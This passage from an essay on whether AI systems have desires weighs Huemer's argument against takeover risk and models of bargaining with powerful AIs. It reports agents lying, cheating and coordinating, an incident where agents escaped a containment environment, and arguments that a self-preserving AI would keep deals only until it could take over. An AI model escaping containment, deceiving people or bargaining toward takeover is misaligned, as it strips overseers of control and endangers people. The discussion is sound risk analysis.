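The evidence about IQ comes from humans, who share most of their emotions and can go to prison for their crimes, so it tells us little about a machine with a different kind of mind. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), Bengio writes that AI agents have recently done things that would count as crimes if a person did them. Huemer could reply that these agents have no genuine desires, so their behaviour is not evidence about machines that have them. That reply would leave his estimate of *a* unchanged, but the incidents would then be evidence for a higher *b*.

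The weakest part of Huemer's case is his assumption that people will create desires deliberately. If desires emerged by accident during training, the engineers might not know that a machine had them. He is right that someone who understood how to produce desires could try to produce good ones, but developers already train systems whose behaviour they cannot fully explain.

Huemer adds that even a hostile superintelligence would probably fail. Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, reportedly had an IQ of 167, but this did not get him out of prison. Huemer expects people to give themselves advantages over an AI that are just as hard to overcome. The Hugging Face break-in counts against this view, since the agents got out of an environment that was supposed to contain them. Fortnow, by contrast, writes on Computational Complexity that he has no doubt a crafty, sentient AI intent on destroying humanity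 could succeed. He is less worried than Yudkowsky because he doubts that computers want anything.

### Bargaining with AI systems

If AI systems had desires that conflicted with ours, people might be able to offer them something in return for peace. Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein have proposed such bargaining to reduce the risk. Bargaining doesn't require machines to feel anything, since companies make bargains too, but it does require a machine's goals to be stable enough that it will still value what it was promised when people deliver it.

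Whether a bargain holds depends on what each side could gain by fighting. Suppose that an AI has a probability w of winning everything in a war, and that fighting would do it damage equivalent to losing a share c of everything, whether it won or lost. On average, fighting is then worth a share of w − c to it, so if it cares only about this average, it will prefer any deal that gives it a larger share. If w is 0.5 and c is 0.2, it will prefer any deal that gives it more than 30 per cent. If w is 0.99 and c is 0.01, the deal must give it more than 98 per cent. People might live well on the remaining 2 per cent, but only if the AI kept the agreement when its advantage grew.

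*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that a self-preserving AI would probably keep a deal only until it could take over. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne doubt that people could deter AI systems far more powerful than themselves. But they think AI systems' pursuit of power is more likely to end in catastrophe if people keep destroying and replacing them, taking the products of their labour and frustrating their goals. Treating AI systems better might therefore reduce the danger, even if it could not guarantee peace.

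Several powerful AI systems might be less dangerous than one, according to a simple model from Cappelen and colleagues. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that each AI has a 30 per cent chance of sharing human interests. If there is only one, humanity has a 30 per cent chance of survival. If there are many and they bargain with one another, the friendly ones could secure about 30 per cent of the world's resources, and humanity would survive. Cappelen and colleagues warn that this reasoning fails if the systems fight, if the unfriendly ones can easily kill everyone, or if the friendly ones are weaker. It also fails if companies train all the systems in much the same way, because they might then all turn out unfriendly.

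Even if desires made no difference to the danger, they could matter to how people ought to treat machines. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen discusses an argument that anything with desires deserves some moral concern, even if it is not conscious, because it can be better or worse off depending on whether it gets what it wants. He doubts that a mere disposition to act is enough, because someone who goes to a dull meeting out of duty is disposed to go but does not want to in the sense that matters for their welfare, which he thinks involves emotion. On some theories, emotions require awareness of changes in one's own body, so current language models could not have them. But Mogensen also shares the philosopher David Chalmers's intuition that it would be wrong to kill conscious, intelligent beings who felt no emotion just to give a hamster a treat. In *Why don't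 you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares sympathise with people who fear that humanity will create thinking machines and treat them cruelly, but they do not think this concern is important to their argument about extinction.
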